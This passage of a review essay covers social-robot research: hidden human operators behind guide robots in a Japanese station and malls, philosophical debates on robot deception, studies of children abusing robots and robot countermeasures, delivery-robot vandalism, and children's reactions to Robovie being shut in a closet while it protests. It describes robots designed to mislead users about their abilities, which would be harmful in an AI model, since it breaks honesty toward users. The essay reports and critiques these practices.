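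The rules did not catch cases where the recogniser mistook one known place for another. The robot then gave fluent directions to the wrong place, and nothing in the conversation looked abnormal. Only the visitor could notice the error, and a visitor who did not know the area would have had no reason to. These are the cases in which relying on the robot would have done harm, and the paper does not report how many there were.

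They may have done little damage, since most visitors were testing the robot. These visitors asked for a vending machine that stood in plain view a few metres away, and many stayed to talk after getting their answer. The visitors who matter for a study of reliance are the smaller number who seemed to want the bus stop or the shopping mall, and who listened, said thank you and left.

### One operator, several robots

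Shiomi and colleagues hoped that a few operators could eventually look after hundreds of robots. In their study, the operator was in control for 57% of the time that visitors were present. The overall figure of 25% (11,527 of 45,900 seconds) makes their hope sound more feasible, but it includes more than seven hours when the robot was idle.

With the operator's help, the robot directed 62 of the 91 visitors correctly. Judging by the other time slots, it would have directed about 27 correctly without that help. The operator spent about five and a half minutes controlling the robot for each extra success, which is probably longer than a clerk at an information desk would need to direct a visitor.

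Suppose a station has four such robots, each needing help 25% of the time, independently of the others. At any given moment, the chance that none needs help is 0.75⁴, or 31.6%, and the chance that exactly one does is 4 × 0.25 × 0.75³, or 42.2%. The other 26.2% of the time, two or more need help at once, and a single operator can attend to only one. On average, the four robots together need one operator's full attention, but a lone operator would have something to do only 68.4% of the time. Nearly a third of the help the robots need would therefore come late or not at all, and the trial showed that visitors do not wait.

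Overlap is more common in busy periods. If all four robots are talking to someone, and each needs help 57% of the time, two or more need it at once 79% of the time. This calculation also underestimates the overlap because it assumes that the robots need help independently, whereas a train brings passengers to all of them together. With a hundred robots, one operator would face about the same 26% overlap as with four if each robot needed help only 1% of the time. The plan therefore depends on software that needs help far less often than Robovie's did.

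Shiomi and colleagues suggest that the robot fill some of the wait by saying "etto", Japanese for "well" or "uh", while the operator or the recogniser works out a reply. A visitor would naturally take this for the robot's own hesitation.

### Robovie in a shopping mall

In *An Affective Guide Robot in a Shopping Mall* (2009), Takayuki Kanda, who also worked on the station trial, and colleagues describe a robot designed to get to know returning customers. It gave directions and recommended shops. Customers could sign up for a radio tag that identified them as they approached, and the robot treated those who came back as acquaintances. An operator made up for the poor speech recognition and dealt with unexpected situations.

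The trial lasted 25 days, and the robot talked to about 100 groups of customers a day. Of 235 people who took part in the study, 63, more than a quarter, went shopping on the basis of what the robot had told them. This is about the best evidence of reliance from these years, but it is weak evidence of overtrust. A poor recommendation would only have meant a short walk for people already at the mall, and without a comparison group we cannot tell how many would have followed a poster. Part of what the participants relied on also came from the operator.

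ATR's researchers tested Robovie in a local mall for three years. For *Robovie as a Mascot*, Sabelli and Kanda (2016) then interviewed and observed visitors. People associated the robot with the mall and saw it mainly as entertainment for children, rather like the costumed mascots that Japanese malls, companies and prefectures use for promotion. Few seem to have regarded it as a useful service. Visitors' opinions about how far the robot acted on its own were unrelated to how it really worked. The interviews were short, but they suggest that people may see a robot for years without learning whether somebody is operating it.

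### What visitors can get wrong

A hidden operator is a person who secretly controls some or all of a robot. Engineers often use one to test a design before the software exists, and they call this the Wizard of Oz method. Visitors to the station and the mall who thought about it believed they were talking to a machine, but part of the time a person was listening and choosing the replies.

Simulated feelings are a separate matter. Valerie's moods, like Minerva's frowns in the Smithsonian, suggested a state of mind that the software did not have. A humanlike body, confident speech or a brochure can also lead people to think a robot sees or understands more than it does. And a robot can make false statements about the outside world, such as naming the wrong exit.

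A hidden operator makes a robot seem more capable than it is, and this impression is particularly hard to correct. In Lee and See's account of trust, people judge a machine partly by how well it has performed. A passenger whom Robovie directs correctly on a day with an operator will credit the robot for the operator's hearing. On a day without one, the robot looks the same but succeeds less than half as often. On questionnaires, visitors rated the robot higher for understanding them, for the clarity of its explanations and for naturalness when an operator was available.

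### The case against deceptive robots

Britain's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council addressed deception in a set of principles of robotics drawn up in 2010. Under the fourth principle, robots should not have deceptive designs that exploit vulnerable users, and "their machine nature should be made transparent". This does not clearly rule out Tank's stories about the CIA. He told them at a university, where they exploited nobody obviously vulnerable, and his screen for a head made it plain that he was a machine. A hidden operator poses nearly the opposite problem, because the visitor does not know that a human is involved.

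Sharkey and Sharkey (2020), in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!*, go further than the British principle. They focus on the person who ends up with the false belief and argue that deception doesn't have to be intended. Carers give ordinary baby dolls to people with dementia, some of whom come to believe that the doll is a real baby and even give up their own bed for it, although the toymaker never planned this. Birds leave the viceroy butterfly alone because it resembles the inedible monarch, and nobody planned its markings either. In the same way, Sharkey and Sharkey argue, if people believe that a robot cares for them, its design has deceived them, whatever the designers intended.

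Tom Sorell and Heather Draper defend a narrower view, which Sharkey and Sharkey discuss. They hold that deception requires creating a false belief on purpose, and that a robot's design deceives only if it makes people think the robot is a real person or animal. They consider deception wrong only when it manipulates people in the deceiver's own interest. By their definition, neither Valerie nor Robovie deceived anyone.

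Sharkey and Sharkey accept some illusions, agreeing that robots can be fun and that a robotic seal can comfort someone with dementia. They object to illusions that cause harm, and they distinguish two kinds of harm. People may become attached to a machine that cannot return the feeling, confide in it, and neglect their friends. People may also overestimate what robots understand, and institutions may then give robots jobs they cannot do, such as running a classroom. The second danger applies more directly to guide robots, whose encounters are usually too short for much attachment. A railway company would make this mistake if it closed its information desk because Robovie had directed 68% of visitors correctly, but left the operator out of its plans.

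Their definition of deception covers every mistake that people believe. They cite the philosopher Sissela Bok, for whom someone who passes on false information in good faith deceives without lying. By that standard, Robovie deceived every visitor whom it misheard and who believed its directions. We therefore need another word to distinguish an error from a design that encourages people to overlook errors. The distinction matters for guide robots because a better microphone would reduce the errors, but the design would still encourage people to overlook those that remained.

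Sharkey and Sharkey doubt that it would help much for a robot to keep reminding people that it is only a machine, because people might become attached to it anyway. They would put the burden of proof on manufacturers, as with medicines, and prohibit robots for young children or vulnerable older people until someone had shown that they do good. They also suggest a quality mark. They acknowledge that some of the dangers to children they describe are speculative, because nobody could ethically run the experiments that would settle the matter.

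*Social robot deception and the culture of trust* (2021) argues that human cooperation depends on trust and that researchers should pay more attention to how robots that deceive affect society in the long term. Such effects may be real, but a six-day trial at one station could not have detected them.

### Stage magic, behaviour and betrayal

The drama students in Pittsburgh probably did not think they were deceiving people. Tank once told a visitor about a disappointing date with the scoreboard at the local football stadium, and the visitor typed "I'm sorry to hear that". The visitor was probably not fooled. Coeckelbergh (2017), in *How to describe and evaluate “deception” phenomena*, describes such cases in terms of magic and performance, with designers and users producing the illusion together, as a conjuror and an audience do.

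Sharkey and Sharkey accept the comparison with a magic show for audiences who know something about robots, but doubt it for small children or people with cognitive limitations. It works well for a robot receptionist in a building full of robotics researchers, but less well for a robot in a station. People at a magic show know there is a trick even if they can't work it out, while a passenger asking for the bus stop has no reason to suspect one.

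Danaher's *Robot Betrayal* gives a more precise definition. A robot deceives when it uses a signal in a way that breaks the normal expectations about such signals, and this serves some further purpose, the robot's own or someone else's. The signal may concern the outside world, as when a medical robot exaggerates an illness to sell treatment. It may also suggest a capacity the robot lacks, which Danaher calls superficial state deception, or conceal one it has, which he calls hidden state deception. The standard example of hidden state deception is a robot that turns its eyes away from someone while a hidden camera keeps filming.

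Danaher argues that simulated feelings mostly do not count as deception. We have no direct access to anyone else's feelings. A woman can judge whether her partner loves her only from what the partner does, and if the behaviour is consistent she is entitled to believe it. Danaher then asks whether other evidence, such as being made of flesh or having a brain, should override behaviour. But some people who have lost much of the usual brain tissue to hydrocephalus behave normally, and nobody thinks this makes their affection fake. So if a robot's behaviour is rich and consistent enough, we should treat the feeling as genuine for moral purposes. This is a claim about what we are justified in believing, and it leaves open what feelings are.

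Valerie would not have passed this test, because it requires complete and consistent behaviour and she misunderstood a quarter of what people typed to her. So Danaher's theory does not oblige anyone to pity her over her boyfriend. The more serious difficulty is that we have evidence about her besides her behaviour. Simmons and colleagues explain that writers scheduled her unhappiness in advance and that software looked it up by date. If we learned that a friend's grief came from a timetable that someone else had written, most of us would reconsider whether it was real, even if the friend's behaviour had been flawless. Danaher's examples of rival evidence concern what a creature is made of, not why it behaves as it does.

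Luisa Damiano and Paul Dumouchel, whose work Danaher discusses, reach his conclusion for a different reason. They hold that people react to a friendly face automatically, without forming any belief about the mind behind it, so a robot's smile need not involve a false belief. This would explain why Pittsburgh visitors said goodbye to a robot they knew was a machine. Andreas Matthias disagrees when a robot claims to have feelings. Sharkey and Sharkey report his view that a machine that says "I love you" necessarily deceives, because nothing in it corresponds to the words. But its makers may foresee the deception without intending it, so this view puts part of the blame on them without accusing them of lying. Matthias also allows that some deception may be acceptable in health care.

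Danaher criticises concealment most strongly, likening it to betrayal by a friend. With any robot, Danaher suggests, we should ask whose purposes its signals really serve. The question suits hidden operators particularly well, since they speak through a robot much as Cyrano de Bergerac, in Edmond Rostand's play, writes love letters for a handsomer man. At the station, the operator and the passenger both wanted correct directions. The researchers also collected data, and they had put up posters about the recording but had not mentioned the operator.

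Hiding the operator is harder to defend when the operator is helping the robot to advertise. *Recommendation effects of a social robot for advertisement-use context in a shopping mall* (Shiomi, Shinozawa and colleagues, 2013) describes a robot that gave out coupons in a mall, again partly under an operator's control. A customer may be quite happy with the coupon, but customers can normally tell when a person is behind a sales pitch.

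Shiomi and colleagues write of their station trial that visitors must be told about the operator if a service uses personal information. The rule is sensible but hard to apply to speech, because people decide for themselves what to tell a robot. Someone who thinks that no human is listening may mention an illness while asking the way to the hospital, and by then it is too late to tell them about the operator.

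### How people judge deception

Shiomi and colleagues thought that telling visitors about the operator would not have changed much, and cite a laboratory experiment by Fumitaka Yamaoka and colleagues. About two-thirds of the participants felt they were interacting with the robot itself, even when the researchers had told them about the operator. Knowing about the operator did not reduce their enjoyment, but it did affect how intelligent they thought the robot was.

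This is a reasonable argument for disclosure, since telling people barely reduces their enjoyment and corrects their estimate of the robot's intelligence. It is weaker as evidence that the secrecy was harmless, because the participants had agreed to take part in an experiment and had nothing private to say. The experiment measured enjoyment, and a person can enjoy a conversation and still object on learning who was listening.

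Markus Kneer's *Can a Robot Lie?* (2021) compared people's judgements of robots and humans who said something false in order to mislead. People were as willing to call the robot's statement a lie as the human's, thought that both intended to deceive, and blamed both to a similar extent. This casts doubt on the hope that the public will pass the blame on to the manufacturer. Many people evidently disagree with Sharkey and Sharkey, who insist that a robot cannot be responsible for anything.

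Andres Rosero and colleagues tested Danaher's three categories directly in *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors* (2024). They gave each of 498 people one of three stories. In one, a care robot told a woman with Alzheimer's disease that her dead husband would be home soon. In another, a cleaning robot filmed a visitor without her knowledge. In the third, a shop robot complained of pain while moving furniture. People disapproved most of the secret filming, as Danaher would predict, and were most tolerant of the false statement to the patient. But they also disapproved of the simulated pain, which Danaher would mostly not count as deception.

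The last result needs some caution because each category had only one story. The differences between categories may partly reflect the stories chosen, which were a kind lie, a breach of privacy and a complaint about work. A robot that lied to a passenger to get them into a particular shop would presumably have done worse than the care robot, and one that claimed to be pleased to see someone would probably have done better than the one that claimed to be in pain.

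Readers of a story also know the truth from the start, whereas visitors to the mall never learned how Robovie worked. In all three stories the robot's behaviour was misleading by design, but at the station the most dangerous falsehood was unintended and came from a misheard word that led to wrong directions.

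## From 2010: visitors who obstruct, insult and hit robots

The engineers who took RHINO to Bonn treated visitors who blocked it as a navigation problem. In *How safe are service robots in urban environments?*, Salvini, Ciaravella and colleagues (2010) focused on the visitors themselves, observing people around robots at a public demonstration in South Korea. They found that young people were extremely curious about the robots and quite often treated them aggressively. They called this aggression bullying, meaning improper or violent behaviour intended to damage a robot or stop it working, and warned that it could seriously hinder the use of robots unless designers dealt with it early.

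Psychologists use the word "bullying" more narrowly, normally to mean repeated aggression in which one side has more power, as Tan, Vázquez and colleagues (2018) note in *Inducing Bystander Interventions During Robot Abuse with Social Mechanisms*. A stranger who kicks a robot once is not a bully in that sense. Tan and colleagues use the term "robot abuse" instead, with a definition from Dražen Brščić's group in Japan. It covers persistent hostile words or acts, and any physical violence, when these go against the robot's role or its likeness to a person or an animal. Under this definition, punching a robot once is abuse, but stepping in front of it once to see what it does is not. Salvini's definition would count both if the person who stepped in front meant to hold the robot up, so figures for abuse depend partly on which definition the researchers used.

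### Robovie in an Osaka mall

IEEE Spectrum's *Children Beating Up Robot Inspires New Escape Maneuver System* describes how Brščić, Takayuki Kanda and colleagues sent a remotely operated Robovie on patrol through a shopping complex in Osaka. When someone stood in its path, the robot politely asked them to step aside, and if they stayed, it drove the other way. Children in unsupervised groups blocked it on purpose. Some insulted it, one calling it an idiot eight times. Others kicked and punched it, and a couple of times a child hit its head with a bottle. According to Elektor's *Robot Gets New Routines to Escape Bullying Children*, they also surrounded the robot so it could not leave, covered its sensors and bent its joints.

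The team then built a statistical model that estimates the probability of abuse from how long people have been interacting with the robot, how crowded the place is, and whether the people nearby are taller or shorter than 1.4 metres. Height is a rough substitute for age, which the sensors cannot measure. Abuse happened mainly when children were in groups and no adult was near.

A robot that reacts only once children have surrounded it cannot get away. Brščić and colleagues therefore combined the model with a simulator of pedestrian movement, so that the robot could predict abuse and leave in time. Suppose three children are standing beside the robot in an empty corridor, and the model gives a 30% probability of abuse. If the simulator predicts a steady flow of adults outside a supermarket 20 metres away, the probability there might be only 5%, and the robot would move to the supermarket.

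Children abused the robot less in the real mall when it used this system. But the robot had to interrupt its task to escape, so the children still disrupted its work, as Nishiwaki, Brščić and Kanda (2024) acknowledge in *Expressing Anger with Robot for Tackling the Onset of Robot Abuse*. This is a bigger problem for a guide than for a patrolling robot, because a guide would have to abandon the visitor it was leading. The rule may also give children a new way to steer the robot, and two or three who worked it out could probably herd it along a corridor. RHINO turned away from blocked passages, which visitors in Bonn exploited, and a robot that drives away from short people and towards tall ones is about as predictable.

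### What the children said afterwards

Tatsuya Nomura, Kanda and colleagues observed the robot over 13 days and interviewed 23 children aged five to nine whom they had seen seriously abusing it. Elektor reports that enjoyment was the reason for 35% of the children and curiosity for 22%, while 17% said they had followed other children. The magazine gives the number of children as 28, but the percentages match 8, 5 and 4 children out of 23, and no whole numbers out of 28 produce them.

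Of the same children, 74% described the robot as human-like and 13% as machine-like, and about half believed that their behaviour was stressful or painful for it. Seeing the robot as a thing therefore seems unlikely to explain why most of them mistreated it, though many people would have guessed that it did.

The sample is small, so 17 children out of 23 is consistent with a true share anywhere from about half to nearly nine-tenths. Nomura and colleagues also interviewed only those who had abused the robot, so we can't tell whether children who walked past thought it more or less human-like. The answers about motive look fairly honest, since more children said they did it for fun than out of curiosity, which would have been easier to admit to an adult.

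### How abuse spreads from child to child

Yamada, Kanda and Tomita (2023), in *Process of Escalating Robot Abuse in Children*, followed nine children who had seriously abused a robot, from when they first came across it until they left. They used the Trajectory Equifinality Model, which maps the different routes by which people reach the same outcome. All nine routes fitted four stages: the child approaches the robot, abuses it mildly, then physically, and then severely.

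At each stage, Yamada and colleagues identified something other people did that moved the child on to the next, and they then looked for these influences in much larger sets of recordings. In 12 hours of data covering 522 children, a child was more likely to approach the robot if other children were already there, and more likely to abuse it, mildly or physically, if another child was doing the same. In 40 hours of data on 363 children who had physically abused the robot, a child was more likely to become more violent if another child joined in or if others encouraged them.

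The 522 children came into the area at about 44 an hour, and the 363 physically abused the robot at about 9 an hour. If the two sets of hours were alike, a rough estimate is that one in five children who came near the robot physically abused it. The true share may well be lower, because researchers who study abuse have good reason to pick hours with plenty of it.

The influences are correlations, which could arise because friends tend to behave alike. A rough group of boys may arrive together and all kick the robot without copying one another. The order of events makes copying more plausible, and so do interviews in which some children said they had followed others. But only an experiment that varied what the first child did could separate copying from similarity between friends.

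If copying is the main cause, the first act matters far more than the later ones. If each child who kicks the robot leads an average of 0.75 others to do the same, one first kick results in an average of 1/(1 − 0.75), or four, children kicking the robot, including the first. Preventing that kick prevents all four. Yamada and colleagues suggested concentrating on the first abusive act by a single child, since abuse is very difficult to stop once several children are involved.

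### An angry robot

Nishiwaki and colleagues report that polite requests, strong language and emotional appeals had all done little to stop the first child in earlier trials. They found one encouraging anecdote, from Scheeff and colleagues, whose robot sometimes met aggressive boys. The robot's angry expressions calmed the boys somewhat, while other emotions tended to make matters worse.

To find out what an angry robot should do, Nishiwaki and colleagues showed ten members of their laboratory videos of the Osaka abuse and asked how they would react in the robot's place. The answers suggested three kinds of anger, and the team compared a robot showing each kind with one that only repeated its request.

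| Robot's manner | What it did when blocked | Called it angry | Called it scary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Asked calmly to pass | 4 of 23 | 0 of 23 |
| Furious | Talked fast, loud and high, turned from side to side, swung an arm | 10 of 23 | 9 of 23 |
| Quiet | Looked down, spoke in a lower voice, moved its arm like a clenched fist | 11 of 23 | 5 of 23 |
| Scolding | Pointed at the child and lectured in adult language | 9 of 23 | 7 of 23 |

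The robot's anger was a number between 0 and 100. It rose by 2 points a second while somebody stood in the way and fell by half a point a second otherwise. The robot behaved normally below 65, showed mild anger from 65 and strong anger from 95. A child who blocked it continuously would see mild anger after 32.5 seconds and strong anger after 47.5. From 100, the robot needed 70 undisturbed seconds to return to normal behavior and 200 for its anger to fall to zero.

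Stepping aside now and then did not help a child much. If a child blocks the robot for a fraction *f* of the time, its anger changes on average by

2*f* − 0.5(1 − *f*) = 2.5*f* − 0.5 points per second,

which is positive whenever *f* is above one-fifth. The robot would eventually become furious with a child who was in its way for only 15 seconds in every minute.

Each of the 23 children met all four versions of the robot in a laboratory, in varying order. An accomplice of the researchers encouraged the child to get in the way and then sat in a corner, and the researchers counted only what the child did alone after that. Children obstructed the normal robot 4.65 times on average and the furious one 2.91 times, a fall of 37%. Neither quiet anger nor scolding made a significant difference, although the children could tell that those robots were angry too. (The paper's overall test statistic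 for the number of obstructions, 12.7, is far too large for the probability and effect size printed beside it. Both of those imply a value of about 3.9, so it is probably a misprint.)

Even the furious robot did not significantly reduce the total time children spent in its way, because a few were not deterred and kept blocking it for long periods. One lay down in front of it and pretended to sleep. Many also discovered that the robot reacted only to people in front of it, and walked behind or beside it without triggering its angry response. The experiment lasted minutes, and nobody knows whether a child who met the furious robot every Saturday would still be afraid of it.

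In an earlier laboratory experiment by Christoph Bartneck and Jun Hu, adults aged 19 to 25 were less willing to destroy a robot that seemed intelligent. To test this idea, Nishiwaki and colleagues made the scolding robot sound clever by giving it long, slightly difficult sentences. The children rated it as more intelligent than the furious and quiet robots, and one compared it to a company president, but they blocked it about as often.

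### Why complaints can backfire

In interviews after the experiment, 13 of the 23 children said they had been curious about or amused by the robot's behaviour. "It was scary, but I wanted to hear what the robot would say," one said. Another felt sorry for the robot but put curiosity first. For these children the robot's complaints were part of the entertainment, much as RHINO's horn had been in Bonn, and adding more levels of anger gives them more to discover.

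Complaints can also put off people who might have helped. Tan and colleagues studied this with Cozmo, a small programmable toy robot that makes noises and facial expressions but does not speak. Each of 48 adults sat at a table with the robot and an actor posing as a second participant. The two people had to learn letters in Braille. The actor got answers wrong on purpose and blamed the robot, at first with insults such as "stupid toy". Later he picked it up, pushed its head down, shook it and finally knocked it over. By then the experimenter had left the room so that the participant would not look to someone in charge.

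The robot ignored the abuse in a third of the sessions. In another third it looked sad, then went blank and stopped responding for 15 seconds. In the rest it acted sad at first and angry later. Five people in the sessions where it got angry said they had helped because its noises annoyed them. Eight people in those sessions thought they had intervened, and none of them said they felt bad for the robot. In the sessions where it shut down, half of the ten people who thought they had intervened said they felt bad for it. Tan and colleagues suspect that the angry robot looked able to defend itself.

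Shutting down affected people's opinions more. On a seven-point scale, they rated the verbal mistreatment at 6.6 when the robot shut down and at about 5.1 in the other two cases. Tan and colleagues conclude that shutting down was the most effective way to motivate people to help. Their results support only part of that, since people did not intervene more often when the robot shut down. With 16 people for each kind of reaction and nearly everyone helping in some way, the experiment had little chance of detecting a difference in behaviour.

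When children abuse Shelly, a robot with a shell, it pulls in its head and limbs and stops all interaction for a while. This reduced the abuse and kept the children engaged, provided the pause was the right length. A child who hits the robot to see it react gets no further reaction, which may be why this works better than complaining. On a guide robot, the same pause would also interrupt a visitor who was asking for directions.

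### Help from bystanders

Tan and colleagues wanted onlookers to step in when people mistreat robots, as children sometimes do when another child is bullied at school. According to research they cite, children intervene unprompted in 20% to 25% of bullying episodes. Another study found that when primary school children intervened, they stopped the bullying more than half the time.

After the actor knocked Cozmo over, 45 of the 48 participants set it upright. Of these, 38 did so in front of him, after about seven seconds on average. Nobody told him outright to stop, but 27 made some discouraging remark, such as asking why he was angry, and 16 moved the robot, usually out of his reach. Nineteen people who had set it upright said afterwards that they had not intervened. People who had not stepped in explained that it was only a toy, that they did not know the man, or that it was not their place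 to tell someone how to treat an object.

The robot's earlier behaviour also made a difference. In half the sessions, it looked happy when someone got a Braille letter right and sad when they got it wrong. Of the people who saw these reactions, 71% reported intervening, compared with 42% of those whose robot did not react. But only 4 of 24 people moved the robot that reacted, while 12 of 24 moved the one that did not. People may have found it more acceptable to move a robot that had no obvious part in the task.

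Other robots can also prompt people to intervene. A later IEEE Spectrum article describes an experiment in which people saw someone abuse a yellow Cozmo robot near other Cozmos, and were more likely to step in when the other robots acted sad. Some told the abuser to stop, and others touched the yellow robot afterwards to check that it was all right.

These were small robots on tables in quiet rooms with nobody else to take responsibility, and the man abusing Cozmo did not threaten the participant. In a mall, an onlooker may face a group of strangers and assume that the robot's owner is watching. One of Tan's participants gave that assumption as the reason for doing nothing. In *Can Robots Be Bullied?*, Sanoubari, Young and colleagues (2021) asked people online about mistreatment of a robot and a human. Most thought both were wrong, but they were less willing to intervene for the robot.

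### Uniforms, alarms and staff

In *Design of Moral Interactions for Service Robots in Public Environments*, Edirisinghe (2024) gave a robot the appearance and manners of a professional security guard and had it manage a queue at a public event for ten days. Many visitors did as it told them, though some ignored it. The trial was about queueing, not attacks on robots, so it is only indirect evidence about abuse. In a separate 11-day trial in a hat shop, a robot made friendly remarks to show customers that it had noticed them. Customers liked it, but it remained unclear whether it prevented any bad behaviour.

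Operators could also station a person beside the robot. Staff and controlled entry may explain why the Robox team saw no serious vandalism at Expo.02. Nishiwaki and colleagues object that constant supervision would often defeat the purpose of using a robot. It would be cheaper for the robot to call someone, but in a shopping centre children can do a lot to it before a guard arrives. Layer and Pollmann, in *Reaction to physical assault*, a design guideline from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, therefore recommend that the robot itself try to stop an assault and prevent the next one, particularly where it works unsupervised.

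### Delivery robots on the street

Delivery robots carry food unattended along pavements in a growing number of cities, and their operators have published the largest counts of trouble with the public. Ali Kashani, chief executive of Serve Robotics, told Semafor that the company has problems with people kicking, riding on or defacing its robots on less than 1% of 100,000 trips. He has also said that 11 of 10,000 recent deliveries were not completed, counting all causes, including falls, faulty infrastructure and human interference. People therefore stopped at most one delivery in about 900.

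Children in the Osaka mall abused the robot far more often than people abuse delivery robots. The 40 hours of mall footage contain about nine physically abusive children an hour. If a delivery takes half an hour, one incident in 100 trips is one in 50 hours, so the mall rate is some 450 times as high. Part of the gap arises because Yamada and colleagues counted every physically abusive child, while a company counts only what it notices and has reason to report a low figure. The rest is probably because a delivery robot passes people once and drives on, whereas the mall robot kept patrolling among children with time to spare.

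Even a rate below 1% adds up over many trips. At 1%, a robot would have a 63% chance of at least one incident in its first 100 trips. Serve pays for repairs as a cost of business, designs its robots to survive being knocked over, and calls the police only in dangerous situations. Its competitor Coco uses an alarm, which its operations manager says tends to deter people. Neither company has published a comparison showing how much its policy helps.

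City records describe some of these incidents. In Chicago, a Coco robot turned up in a canal in July 2025, and somebody flipped three Serve robots that December, one of them during a delivery, the Chicago Tribune (2026) reports. In Philadelphia in March 2026, someone sat on an Uber Eats robot, and another person wrote "DESTROY ME PLZ" on it, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Days later, Fox News reports, people kicked another robot until it fell over and then put it back on its wheels, much as Tan's participants had done with Cozmo.

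Philadelphia was already known for the 2015 decapitation of hitchBOT, a friendly-looking robot that had hitchhiked through Canada, Germany and the Netherlands. Police there did not investigate the two delivery robot incidents, though they said that vandals could face charges of criminal mischief. In Sheffield, however, the manufacturer Starship went to the police after someone spray-painted "off our streets" on two of its robots, according to Futurism.

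### Why people do it

Avride, which makes the robots in Philadelphia, attributes the incidents to curiosity. It told Fox News that some people "test" robots by stepping in front of them, and that this is an expected phase while they get used to the technology. Curiosity also fits the Osaka interviews, the young people Salvini described and most of what happened in the early museums. It is a poor explanation of the graffiti in Sheffield, because the person who wrote it seems to have already held firm views.

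Resentment explains the graffiti better than it explains the behaviour of children in the Osaka mall, since few young children are likely to have resented the robots. Residents of Chicago have complained about delivery robots so often that the city created a separate category for them on its complaints line, according to Popular Science. More than 3,600 people have signed a petition for a citywide ban, and one alderman temporarily banned two companies from a ward. These people object to robots taking up the pavement, and have protested mostly through petitions.

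If curiosity is the main cause, incidents per trip should fall in the months after robots arrive in a district, but if resentment is the main cause, they should hold steady or rise as the robots become more numerous. The companies could settle which explanation is right by publishing monthly incident figures for each district, but they publish only totals.

Believing that a robot has some sort of mind evidently does not stop a child from hitting it. Most of the abusive children in Nomura's study described the robot as human-like, and about half thought it was in distress. Some evidence does support the common assumption that robots invite abuse because they have no mind. The adults who were reluctant to destroy an intelligent robot in Bartneck and Hu's experiment fit this idea, as does the child who told Nishiwaki's team that robots "don't have a heart".

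Imitation explains how a few curious children become a crowd, but not why the first one starts. Drink also plays a part among adults. Police arrested a man in Japan in 2015 for kicking a robot in a shop, and another in Silicon Valley in 2017 for knocking over a security robot. Both men had been drinking. These cases probably don't all have the same cause, and a remedy that works for one may not work for another. A closed shell may bore a curious child, but it would not deter a drunk man or an opponent with a spray can.

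### Whether abuse harms anyone

When people damage a robot, its owner pays for repairs, but other people can also be affected. A large robot may fall on somebody when a child pushes it, and a damaged one can leave a customer waiting or block a pavement. Even a robot that nobody has attacked can be dangerous to pedestrians. In Chicago, a man running for a bus tripped over a Serve robot and needed stitches.

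Bystanders may find the abuse upsetting. Tan's participants scored 5.7 out of 7 for personal distress when the robot shut down, and 4.5 when it reacted with sadness and anger. The scale covers whether people empathised with the robot, felt sad that it needed help and were comfortable with how the other person treated it. It measures something milder than "distress" suggests, but participants were evidently uncomfortable.

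The more serious worry is that hurting robots makes people crueller to one another. Nishiwaki and colleagues suggest that letting schoolchildren freely torment a robot could encourage them to bully classmates. Nomura (2023), in *Robot Abuse and Robot Addiction*, also discusses how abusing robots might harm children and what adults should do about it. People usually compare robot abuse with cruelty to animals, which tends to go together with violence towards people, but the same temperament could produce both kinds of cruelty without either causing the other. The Osaka researchers observed children only until they left the robot, so they could not tell how the children behaved later.

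When the children said that the robot was in pain, they may have been pretending, roughly as children do with toy soldiers. If they believed it, they went on hitting something they thought could suffer, which is disturbing even if they were wrong. An informal test by the radio programme Radiolab, recounted in IEEE Spectrum, suggests something between pretence and belief. Children held a Barbie doll upside down for a long time without concern but quickly let go of a live hamster. When they held a Furby, a furry robot that protests loudly at being upside down, they said they knew it was a toy but still worried that they were hurting it.

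The case that the abuse wrongs the robot itself is the weakest, because Robovie's behaviour was far too limited to pass Danaher's test for feelings that we should treat as genuine. But the robot in the mall was remotely operated, and an operator with an audio feed would have heard the insults.

Philosophers who think a robot cannot be wronged can still object to people abusing it, because of the effects on other people. Nishiwaki and colleagues set out this argument and then ask whether it justifies frightening children. The furious robot was the only one of the three angry versions that reduced obstruction, and also the one that most children called scary. They would use such anger sparingly, after polite requests and anything else likely to work, and let it build more slowly than in their experiment. In a school, they would want parents and teachers to agree first. They also give the argument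 for never using it, that adults should teach children to leave robots alone, as they teach them not to torment animals.

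## From 2012: what children believe about robots and do at their request

Most of the children who seriously abused Robovie in the Osaka mall described it as human-like. Children treated the same kind of robot far better in an American experiment involving Takayuki Kanda, who had also worked on the mall studies. In that experiment, reported in *Robovie, You’ll Have to Go into the Closet Now* (Kahn, Kanda and colleagues, 2012), 90 children were introduced to Robovie one at a time, 30 each aged 9, 12 and 15.

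### A robot in a closet

Each child spent 15 minutes with the robot in a laboratory. Robovie shook hands, explained the coral in an aquarium, asked the child to move a ball out of its way and played a guessing game. Then a second experimenter came in, told Robovie that nobody needed it any more, and led it by the arm to a closet. Robovie protested that it had not finished its turn, that the remark hurt its feelings, and that it was scared of being in the closet.

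Every child moved the ball, and 94% hugged the robot when it asked for a hug. But no more than 4% said anything in its defense while the experimenter put it away. The children were more sympathetic in the 50-minute interview that followed.

| Children who said that | Age 9 | Age 12 | Age 15 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robovie has feelings | 67% | 70% | 43% | 60% |
| Robovie could be their friend | 83% | 87% | 60% | 77% |
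| they could trust it with a secret | 60% | 60% | 50% | 57% |
| putting it in the closet was wrong | 57% | 70% | 37% | 54% |
| it should get paid for teaching all day | 50% | 50% | 24% | 42% |
| a person cannot own it | 13% | 20% | 10% | 14% |

For comparison, 98% of the children thought it wrong to put a person in the closet, and all the children thought it fine to put a broom there. Kahn and colleagues also applied a stricter test of whether a child saw the act as immoral. The child had to call it wrong, call it wrong even in a country where everyone did it, and give a reason based on fairness or the victim's welfare. 31% of the children passed this test for Robovie, and 74% passed it for a person.

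Few children objected to people owning or selling the robot, Robovie. But 63% objected when the researchers described a world with no humans, in which aliens sold Robovie to other aliens. Kahn and colleagues used aliens to remove human interests from the question, and the answers suggest that many children think a robot matters somewhat but its owner matters more. Alternatively, children may expect aliens in a story to be villains.

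A hidden operator controlled Robovie throughout, and the researchers had scripted its protest. At the end of the interview, they told each child that another child thought a person at a computer was controlling the robot, and 81% said that child was wrong. Kahn and colleagues used an operator because they wanted behaviour that no robot could yet produce, so the results are better evidence of children's reactions to future robots than to those in museums in 2012. No comparison group saw Robovie go quietly into the closet, so we can't tell how much of the children's sympathy came from its protest.

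Kahn and colleagues write that more than half of the 15-year-olds regarded Robovie as having a mind, a social life and some moral standing. In their own grouping of the children, however, only 12 of the 30 were in the groups that scored high on both the mental and the social questions, and 14 were in the group with moderate to low scores on everything.

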